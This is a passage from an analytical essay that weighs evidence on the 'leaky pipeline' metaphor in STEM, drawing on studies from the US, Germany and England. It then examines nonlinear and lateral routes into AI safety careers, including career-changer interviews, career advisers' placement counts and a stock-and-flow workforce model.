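Miller and Wai (2015), in *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women than men*, tested the other claim for the step from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate. Following students forward would have taken decades, so they used retrospective data from two American surveys from 2010, one of 77,188 college graduates and one of 31,462 people with doctorates, in which people reported their degrees and when they earned them. For each group of graduates, they estimated the share who went on from a bachelor's degree to a doctorate in the same field, which they call the persistence rate.

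The table gives their results for physical science, engineering, mathematics and computing combined. The rates come from their estimated counts of US citizens.

| Year of bachelor's degree | Women who earned a doctorate | Men who earned a doctorate | Women's rate as a share of men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971–75 | 3.2% | 5.1% | 63% |
| 1976–80 | 3.4% | 5.6% | 60% |
| 1981–85 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 66% |
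| 1986–90 | 2.7% | 4.1% | 65% |
| 1991–95 | 3.4% | 3.5% | 97% |
| 1996–2000 | 2.8% | 3.0% | 95% |

Women who graduated in the 1970s and 1980s leaked from the pipeline between the bachelor's degree and the doctorate, but this leak had almost disappeared for those who graduated in the 1990s. In the earliest group, there were 5.9 men for every woman at the bachelor's level and 9.3 at the doctoral level. For 1991–95, the figures were 3.1 and 3.2. Women were still far outnumbered, but the imbalance already existed by the end of college.

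The gap between the sexes closed mainly because men became less likely to take a doctorate. Women's rate was about the same in the early 1990s as in the early 1970s, although it rose in physical science. A university that judged its efforts to keep women in science only by this gap could have claimed success without keeping any more of them.

Some of the later graduates may have finished doctorates after 2010, so the rates for the last groups are a bit low. When Miller and Wai gave every group the same number of years to finish, the gap still closed. Late finishers probably don't explain the fall in men's rate either, because only about 11% of these doctorates come more than 15 years after the first degree, and men's rate had fallen by almost a third between the first group and the graduates of 1991–95.

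Men and women can persist at equal rates even if they are treated differently. Miller and Wai cite an experiment in which STEM professors ignored emails from prospective female doctoral students more often than those from prospective male students. The women who stayed may have put up with worse conditions, or advantages elsewhere may have made up for the bias, but persistence rates don't measure either.

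### Germany and England

Most of this evidence is American, and students elsewhere choose their subjects at different ages. Stefani, Minor and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical challenges in assessing the 'leaky STEM pipeline'*, found that in Germany women's share of STEM fell clearly only when people left education for work. Their share showed no clear pattern in career aspirations between grades 9 and 12, and it rose between the careers students aspired to in grade 12 and the subjects they chose at university.

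Stefani and colleagues also explain why studies disagree so much. Studies differ in how they define STEM, whether they count what students hope to do or only what they actually do, and whether they follow the same people over time or compare different people at one time. Each of these choices can make a leak appear or disappear in the results.

BlueSci reports, for example, that about as many girls as boys in English schools study science for GCSEs, the exams pupils take at around 16. At A level, two years later, girls outnumber boys in the sciences as a whole but make up only about 20% of physics students. A researcher would therefore find a large leak of girls at 16 when counting only physics, but none when counting all sciences together.

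In *STEM education in England*, Banerjee and Graham (2023) reviewed official reports, policy documents and earlier research, and concluded that the pipeline metaphor can be ambiguous and that people should use it with caution. That's sensible advice, but because their paper is a review of existing reports, it is weaker evidence than the German study on whether the pipeline leaks.

### What "leak" implies

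Some objections would apply even if the counts were perfect. The word "leak" implies that every departure is a bad outcome. BlueSci's example is Angela Merkel, who would count as a failure in a STEM pipeline because she took a doctorate in quantum chemistry and later became Germany's chancellor.

The pipeline image also leaves out people who enter STEM partway through. Wu and Uttal (2020), in *Beyond the Leaky Pipeline*, point out that some students switch into STEM from another major, while others add it as a second major. Nor does the image account for people who leave science and later return.

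It is less clear whether the metaphor implies that the people who leave are at fault. Taken literally, it implies that the pipe is, but some women hear it differently. Miller and Wai quote a Twitter user who felt that talk of a leaky pipeline amounted to calling her a "drip", and another who thought it made women feel guilty for choosing what they wanted. A few tweets are only anecdotes, as Miller and Wai acknowledge, but they do show that a phrase meant to criticize institutions can sound like criticism of the people who left them.

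Taking the pipeline metaphor literally also ignores people's reasons for leaving. A woman might leave a laboratory because her supervisor mistreats her or because she has found work she prefers. The university should fix the mistreatment, but keeping her from work she prefers would mean talking her out of a good decision.

Critics of the pipeline metaphor have suggested gentler metaphors, including a network of pathways and a braided river whose channels split, shift and rejoin. These better describe people who enter STEM late. But "pathway" still implies that a STEM career is the proper destination and that anyone who chooses another career has left the path.

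### Disparities that the counts do find

Researchers should keep counting people at each stage, even though the pipeline metaphor is clumsy. Miller and Wai reached their conclusion by calculating conversion rates for men and women, as a pipeline model requires. If researchers had dropped the model in the 1980s, they might not know that this leak had closed.

Different groups also face different problems. At one large American research university, women were less likely than men to graduate in STEM because fewer of them intended to when they arrived, according to a summary of *Pathways of opportunity in STEM*. Nationally, Black and Latino students enter college as interested in STEM as white students but are much more likely to switch majors or leave college, according to Campus Technology's *Racial Disparities in STEM Graduation Rates* (2019). The study it describes, *Does STEM Stand Out*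 (2019), found racial and ethnic inequality in STEM degrees that didn't appear in other fields. A college that assumed it was losing women and minority students at the same stage would probably choose the wrong remedy for some of them.

These findings also show a gap in the Rutgers study. It leaves out students who never finished college, so it can't measure one of the two ways colleges lose Black and Latino scientists.

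Grades suggest that some students who leave STEM majors could have done the work. *Gender inequities throughout STEM* (2020) found that women who dropped STEM majors had higher average grades than the men who dropped them. In some majors, these women's grades were comparable to those of the men who stayed.

Knowing where people leave a pipeline doesn't explain why they leave. *How Have Rates of Persistence, Loss, and Relocation Changed*, a chapter in *Talking About Leaving Revisited*, a book on why students switch out of STEM, used a statistical model in which belonging to an underrepresented minority didn't by itself predict switching. But a third of minority women with lower mathematics scores switched, compared with 14% of all students. The chapter attributes an important part of the extra risk for students of colour to poor preparation at high school, so the best time to prevent those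 students from switching in college may be several years earlier.

Losses at later transitions can be just as specific. An editorial, *Underrepresentation of Women in Science*, describes a study by Kahn and Ginther of engineers between 1993 and 2010. Most of the retention gap between men and women came from women who left paid work altogether around the time they had children. Among graduates working full-time seven or eight years after their degree, men and women were equally likely to have stayed in engineering, and single women without children were more likely to stay than single men without children. An employer with these results would look at parental leave and ways back into work before trying to make engineering more appealing to women.

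Miller and Wai think the pipeline describes academic careers after the doctorate fairly well. Someone with a doctorate in history can't realistically become a physics professor without a second doctorate, whereas a school pupil who likes history can still choose physics at university. The model works best when each stage is required for the next. But even after the doctorate, only some fields lose women faster than men. In biology, women's share falls sharply between earning a doctorate and applying for permanent-track posts at research universities. The fall is much smaller in physics and engineering, which have fewer women to begin with.

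### From accuracy to policy

The cohort studies test whether the metaphor is accurate by tracking who enters and leaves science and engineering. They don't show whether the metaphor has led governments to spend money badly, and there is less evidence for that claim.

Cannady and colleagues argue that pipeline thinking leads to policies that do little to enlarge or diversify the workforce. The Afterschool Alliance's *Examining pathways to STEM college majors and careers* (2015) summarises their case as a decade of such policies with no significant effect on the workforce's size or make-up. But nobody knows what would have happened without those policies, and the number of STEM degrees awarded by American colleges has since risen, from about 279,000 in 2010 to 487,000 in 2024. The claim of failure therefore looks dated, at least for numbers, though the policies may not have caused the rise,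 because computing jobs or a weak market for other graduates might have attracted students anyway.

Miller and Wai report a calculation that is more useful for deciding how to spend a budget. Women earned 25% of American bachelor's degrees in physical science, engineering, mathematics and computing. If colleges had kept women in these majors at the same rate as men, the share would have risen only to 27%. By the formula above, women's retention was already about 90% of men's. Closing that gap would have been worthwhile for the women concerned, but women's share of the degrees would have risen more if women in other majors had been persuaded to switch into these fields as often as men do.

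Salzman and colleagues similarly conclude that, for students in general, colleges should give as much attention to attracting students from other majors as to keeping the ones they have. Their counts show that many students can be attracted, but not what it costs to attract one more.

*Beyond "The Pipeline"*, a post on Scientific American's former blog network, credits the metaphor with focusing attention on scientific careers but argues that it now limits how people see both the problems and the solutions. That is plausible, since an official who thinks only about leaks has little reason to look for late entrants. But researchers can easily count late entrants as well as leaks. *STEM Career as a Pathway* (Li, Kirk and Oseguera, 2025) compared the careers American high school students wanted in 2012 with the careers they wanted four years later. It sorted the students into those who intended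 a STEM career both times, those who had dropped the plan, those who had newly adopted it, and those who intended one neither time. A pipeline study would normally report the first two groups, but the same survey answers are enough to count all four.

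## Lateral, late-career and other nonlinear routes

No survey seems to have followed people into AI safety over many years, the way American surveys have followed science students. The evidence about unusual routes comes from interviews, personal accounts and career advisers' counts. It shows what kinds of routes exist but not how common they are.

Some people skip the usual stages and get a job in AI safety without a course or fellowship. Others bring skills from another career and join at a middle or senior level, which is called lateral entry. Some leave the field and return years later. Others help reduce the risks from AI without ever joining the field, for example by donating money or by drafting sensible rules in an ordinary government job.

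Nonlinear routes into AI safety can overlap. According to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*, putting safety measures into an AI company's products takes a senior software engineer, and the companies rely heavily on engineers they already employ. An engineer who moves into safety work from within the company enters laterally and skips every stage of the pipeline, so no course or fellowship has a record of them.

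### Agarwalla and Khandelwal's interviews

Between July and September 2019, Vaidehi Agarwalla and Benjamin Skubi interviewed about 22 effective altruists who were seriously considering a career change or already making one, and followed up in February 2020. Agarwalla and Khandelwal found it hard to identify stages that the interviewees shared, because each person's history was so complicated. They settled on discovery, learning, exploration, transition and long-term retention, but called this a very preliminary mapping.

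One interviewee, Daniel, found 80,000 Hours in 2013 or 2014 while working for a local charity in a big American city. He liked the ideas, but the advice changed too quickly for him to use. Instead, he researched automation himself to find a well-paid job that machines were unlikely to take over. He then completed a three-year course to become a nurse practitioner and planned to give away half his income. He had little contact with other effective altruists and never went through a clear exploration stage. More than six years after he discovered the movement, he was still acting on its ideas, although he was struggling to enjoy his job.

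Carla was much more involved in the effective altruism community. She lived in Berkeley, where it was all around her, attended its main conference every year, and had worked as a technical AI researcher. But research suited her badly, and she felt guilty that she was a perfect fit for a priority career and had no motivation to do it. It took her some time to get over this, and she then decided to focus on mental health and start doing therapy work.

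CEA's funnel ranks people by engagement, and it fits neither Daniel nor Carla well. Daniel's giving would place him in its innermost circles, but he spent hardly any time with the community. Carla would count as a loss if the funnel ended in an AI safety job, though she may well have been right to leave.

Agarwalla and Khandelwal object that the funnel defines people by what they contribute to the movement rather than to the world, and implies that the straight route to the core is best. They think it therefore neglects people loosely connected to the movement, active members who may never reach the core, and people who leave. An active member might need several years before making a big change, and could become disillusioned if organisers cared only about those moving towards the core.

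These criticisms are fair, but the interviews are weaker evidence against stages than they first appear. People in the middle of a career change probably have more complicated histories than people who went smoothly from a student group to a job. All five cases that Agarwalla and Khandelwal describe in detail also fit their stages roughly in order, except that Daniel's has no exploration stage. The cases differ more in how long each stage took and where the person ended up.

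Agarwalla and Khandelwal's alternative is to follow each person's relationship with effective altruism over time and ask what would help that person do more good. They admit that this is a poor way to set priorities, because it ignores how much more some people can contribute than others and doesn't tell an organiser whom to help or when. However, they also point out that it is often hard to predict who will have the most impact, so an organiser who uses the funnel to choose may be guessing too.

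### People who never join

David Nash, who worked for the London effective altruism group, thought organisers paid too much attention to engaged members. He distinguished the "community" from a much larger "network" of people who are interested in the ideas but may not know anyone else who is. Someone in the network might look for advice once every few years, when making a donation or changing jobs.

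Nash supposed that 90% of interested people were in the network and 10% in the community. If people in both groups achieved equally much on average, the network would account for 90% of the total. If community members achieved three times as much on average, the network would still account for 75%. The community would account for more than half only if its members achieved more than nine times as much on average.

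The 90% figure and the assumption of equal averages were both guesses, and some commenters thought a ratio above nine was quite plausible. One said they would be surprised if the typical community member were less than ten times as effective. Another pointed out that leading organisations in the movement believed in differences of 100 times or more. Nash replied that the network also included exceptional people, such as senior civil servants and people with 20 years in business, and probably had more of them because it was larger.

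Even if Nash was right about the totals, organisers can't tell from them where their time would do the most good. A senior civil servant who does excellent work without help might gain little from an evening with the local group. Nash's own proposal was modest. He wanted people in the network to have one to three more useful contacts, preferably in their own profession, and didn't want to press them to attend many events.

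The equivalent in AI safety might be an official who once took an online course and now writes rules for AI companies. A count of staff at AI safety organisations would not include her.

### Experienced people trying to get in

Job advertisements suggest that lateral entry should be common. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found that 46% of open jobs at eight AI safety organisations had explicitly senior titles, while only 6% were suitable for people early in their careers. Eight organisations is a small sample, and many senior jobs are never advertised publicly, but few people straight out of a fellowship could fill a post as director or chief of staff.

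Two people who were themselves trying to move into AI safety studied how outsiders get jobs in the field. They began with employers, contacting about 20 organisations and hearing back from 12. By the time they published their first article in 2026, they had done seven interviews, including a second interview with one person, and received one written answer. Most of the organisations worked on field-building or governance.

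The most consistent finding was that knowing someone was the surest way into the field. Open hiring rounds often attracted few applicants, or applicants without the background knowledge employers wanted. But one small research organisation didn't consider hiring a serious problem, because it had recently filled an operations job through a referral. Both experiences could be typical, since an employer who finds a good candidate through a friend has no reason to notice the outsiders who never heard about the job.

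For their second article, the pair interviewed 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field, along with seven organisation leaders and people who work on recruitment or training. One of the professionals went through eight hiring stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Nine said they didn't know what evidence of ability employers wanted to see, and three organisations found it hard to judge credentials from outside the field. Many candidates received little or no explanation when employers rejected them.

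Money also limited who could keep trying. At least three of the professionals had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Three had obtained a career grant or a paid fellowship, but one person who switched successfully still found the grants hard to understand from the outside. Seven of the 18 had come to feel they couldn't keep up the same effort. Five had started building something of their own, such as a consultancy, instead of waiting to be hired.

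Assumptions about other professions can also hinder career changers. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. In the commenter's experience, public health workers constantly face new problems with too little information, which sounds like good preparation.

The interviews are much better evidence of what obstacles experienced professionals face than of how many people those obstacles stop, so the seven people who were close to giving up can't be used to estimate a drop-off rate. Most of the 18 came forward because of the first article, which was about how hard it is to get in, so people who were struggling had more reason to respond. The pair also didn't separate those who had already found jobs from those who were still looking.

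### Three attempts to switch

Individual accounts can show the order of events. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Marais (2026) describes six months of trying to find work in the field as a freelance web designer. She became worried after watching a video about AI in late 2025 and took an introductory course on effective altruism. She then volunteered for two AI safety organisations, redesigning one's website and the other's events page, while supporting herself with commercial projects. She took a short course on AI safety only after several months of this. By June 2026 she had some promising leads but no paid contract.

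Marais had been contributing to AI safety almost from the start, but counting the programmes she had completed would have placed her near the beginning. Several people had advised her to write in public to show her commitment, but she doubted that this was a good use of an operations specialist's time. A commenter who wanted to hire generalists agreed, and preferred applicants to demonstrate success at the job they were applying for. Marais also worried that organisations could easily take advantage of people who must work for free to get paid work and who feel they should make sacrifices for the cause.

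*From comfort zone to frontiers of impact* (2025) describes a successful late-career move into AI safety. Jim was a 57-year-old urban planning consultant in 2023, when conversations with his son led him to consider working on AI risk instead of retiring. By the end of 2024, he had spent about 740 hours on the switch, or more than four months of full-time work, and had talked one to one with around 140 people. He sent 51 applications between the start of 2024 and April 2025 and reports 50 rejections. In June 2025, he became operations director at MATS.

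Jim noticed that he already had the main skills he was offering MATS before he began switching careers. He had spent the switch learning the field's language, finding out which organisations did what, and working with people who could vouch for him. Three of his references came from contract work and a training programme he did during that time. He could do this because he had savings, a supportive family, a part-time job and no deadline for finding a new job.

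If this is typical of senior people, the field is using courses and volunteering partly as a slow way to decide whom to trust. One of the professionals interviewed in 2026 suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former American government programme. Candidates took one assessment that every federal agency recognised, and those who passed got two paid years to see whether the work suited them. AI safety has many small employers, so a shared assessment would help only if enough of them accepted the results.

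*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes a software developer in Canada who took a master's degree to move into AI policy. The developer won scholarships, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for AI crises, and did a government internship. After graduating, they applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation with vacancies that was linked to the International AI Safety Report. People who seemed well placed to judge had told the developer they sounded "super-qualified", but they got no interviews and gave up about a year after the internship ended.

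The developer thinks they overestimated how many such jobs existed in Canada and had too little policy experience to look like a safe choice. It's hard to know whether an employer missed a good candidate. But the developer trained at a university instead of on an AI safety programme, so fellowship and course records probably wouldn't show this loss.

Jim, by contrast, took three courses on AI safety and related risks, so their organisers could truthfully list him among alumni with jobs in the field. Lateral entrants can therefore raise a course's placement rate even when they already had the skills that got them hired. Other lateral entrants may barely appear in alumni records. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* is by someone who ran a school in Abu Dhabi for ten years and later found a full-time job in AI safety.

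### What career advisers count

Organisations that help people change careers are well placed to count who succeeds. Successif is the most relevant to AI safety because it focuses on mid-career and senior professionals who want to reduce the risks from AI. Its *Challenges from career transitions and what to expect* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 people. One person talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable job. Another volunteered for four organisations that hadn't advertised for help, and ended up on an advisory board.

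Successif warns that some people spend too long studying because it feels safer than applying for jobs. This fits Jim's experience, since he already had the core skills he needed. But Successif doesn't report how many of the 200 changed jobs, so readers can't tell whether the successful examples are typical.

High Impact Professionals runs the Impact Accelerator Program, a free six-week course for experienced people who want careers that do more good. The table compares three of the organization's published counts, which overlap.

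| Group | Participants | Moved into "high-impact" careers | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First four rounds, in an earlier count | 143 | 38 | 27% |
| Everyone who took part in 2024 | 130 | 43 | 33% |
| First seven rounds, in a later count | 359 | 79 | 22% |

The latest of these figures comes from High Impact Professionals' *Applications Open for HIP’s Impact Accelerator Program*. People from the recent rounds had less time to find a job, so the lower share doesn't necessarily mean that the course got worse.

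The definition of success matters even more. *Applications Open for the Impact Accelerator Program for EA Professionals* reports, in a slightly earlier count, that 76 of the 359 had changed careers and another 167 were "taking concrete steps", including skilled volunteering. Counting both groups as successes would raise the rate from 21% to 68%. Someone like Marais could stay in the second group for a long time without earning anything from the field.

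In its review of 2025, High Impact Professionals says it removed a small number of earlier transitions that never happened. This is good practice, and it suggests that the original count included some planned transitions. The organisation estimates that it supported more than 50 transitions that year with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff. It also keeps a directory of people looking for work, which had more than 4,000 profiles and 22 confirmed hires at the time of reporting, or about one hire for every 180 profiles. That rate is low, but adding a profile takes very little effort.

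None of these numbers is specific to AI safety. Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals* describes the organisation's work as covering global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks, and some of the people it counts founded companies to give money away. It doesn't report how many of the 88 transitions it lists were in AI safety.

Probably Good also covers many causes. Its *We grew ~10x last year* (2026) reports that, over roughly a year and a half, the organization helped more than 85 people into what it considers impactful careers and held more than 500 advice calls. Some of those people may have been helped by its job board or career guides instead of a call, so the two figures don't give a success rate for the calls. Probably Good judges its own influence partly by asking people how likely they were to make the change without it, but calls this "very much a work in progress".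 Coefficient Giving says that Probably Good caters mainly to students and people early in their careers, so even a better figure would be little evidence about late entrants.

High Impact Professionals could make its numbers much more useful by separating them by cause area and reporting each round's results after the same interval. Successif could start by publishing how many of its advisees found a job in AI safety within a year.

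### Other ways to draw the picture

A pathways model describes several common routes instead of one, as Cannady and colleagues did for STEM. For AI safety, the routes might include students who take courses and fellowships, engineers who transfer within a company, and officials who move into AI policy. Field-builders could still count the people on each route, but they would have to define the routes first. In such a small field, some routes would have very few people.

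The individual model that Agarwalla and Khandelwal prefer suits a career adviser, whose job is to work out what is holding one person back. It would have helped Carla more than a chart showing how close she was to the core. But there is no obvious way to combine 200 individual journeys into a decision about which programme to fund.

A stock-and-flow model is better for counting. The stock is the number of people working in the field, and the flows are the people who enter or leave in a given period:

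workers next year = workers now + hires through courses + lateral hires + returners − leavers

A funnel or pipeline model doesn't require everyone to follow the same order. In an invented field with 1,000 workers, another 1,000 people finish an introductory course each year. Employers hire 200 newcomers a year, half because of the course and half laterally from other careers. Another 20 people return after time away, and a tenth of the workforce leaves. After a year, the field has 1,120 workers (1,000 + 100 + 100 + 20 − 100).

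Now suppose that 60 of the 100 lateral hires also took the course while changing jobs, but employers would have hired them without it. To keep the timing simple, everyone takes the course and starts work in the same year. The course organisers look up their former students and find 160 with new jobs in the field.

| Question | Answer from the course's records | Actual answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
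| How many newcomers got in because of the course? | 160 (16% of students) | 100 (10% of students) |
| How many newcomers did employers hire? | 160 | 200 |

The course-to-job rate of 16% overstates the course's effectiveness and understates the supply of new workers. A funder who relied on it would expect doubling the course's size to add 160 hires, but it would add only 100, assuming the extra students were just as good and employers had jobs for them. The funder would also expect nobody new to join if the course closed, though 100 people a year would still arrive from other careers.

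The model can also be used to compare recruitment with retention. Hiring 10% more people through the course adds ten workers in the first year, and so does cutting the share of workers who leave from 10% to 9%. If the other flows stay the same, after five years the extra hiring has added 41 workers and the lower departure rate has added 52. Better retention has the larger effect because it applies to the whole workforce, which is growing.

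The flows can affect each other, though. If employers had a fixed number of vacancies, extra course graduates might take jobs from lateral entrants and leave the total unchanged. Someone who leaves an AI safety institute for a government job may also do more good there, so not every departure is a loss. The model could include a second stock of people who contribute from outside the field, but counting them would be about as difficult as counting Nash's network.

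Most of the data needed to use the model with real numbers doesn't seem to be public. Employers could collect much of it by asking new hires what their previous job was and which programmes they attended and when, and by asking leavers where they are going. Without the dates, employers would repeat the mistake with the 60 lateral hires.

### One programme with one entrance

A funnel is still the right tool for a single programme that everyone enters in the same way. A fellowship's organisers know how many applicants they lose at each step of selection. Few people enter laterally, and the process takes months rather than years. The counts can reveal problems that twenty-two life stories would not. For example, if half the applicants abandon the form on the second page, the organisers can see that and shorten it.

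Agarwalla and Khandelwal agree that the funnel works for an organisation hiring staff or a group that wants its members to become more active. They also think it suits people whose careers follow similar, fairly straight routes, which may describe many students who go from an AI safety group to a fellowship.

A programme's funnel is misleading when used to describe the whole field. BlueDot's records can correctly show that Marais finished a short course in 2026, but by then she had been working for two AI safety organisations for months.
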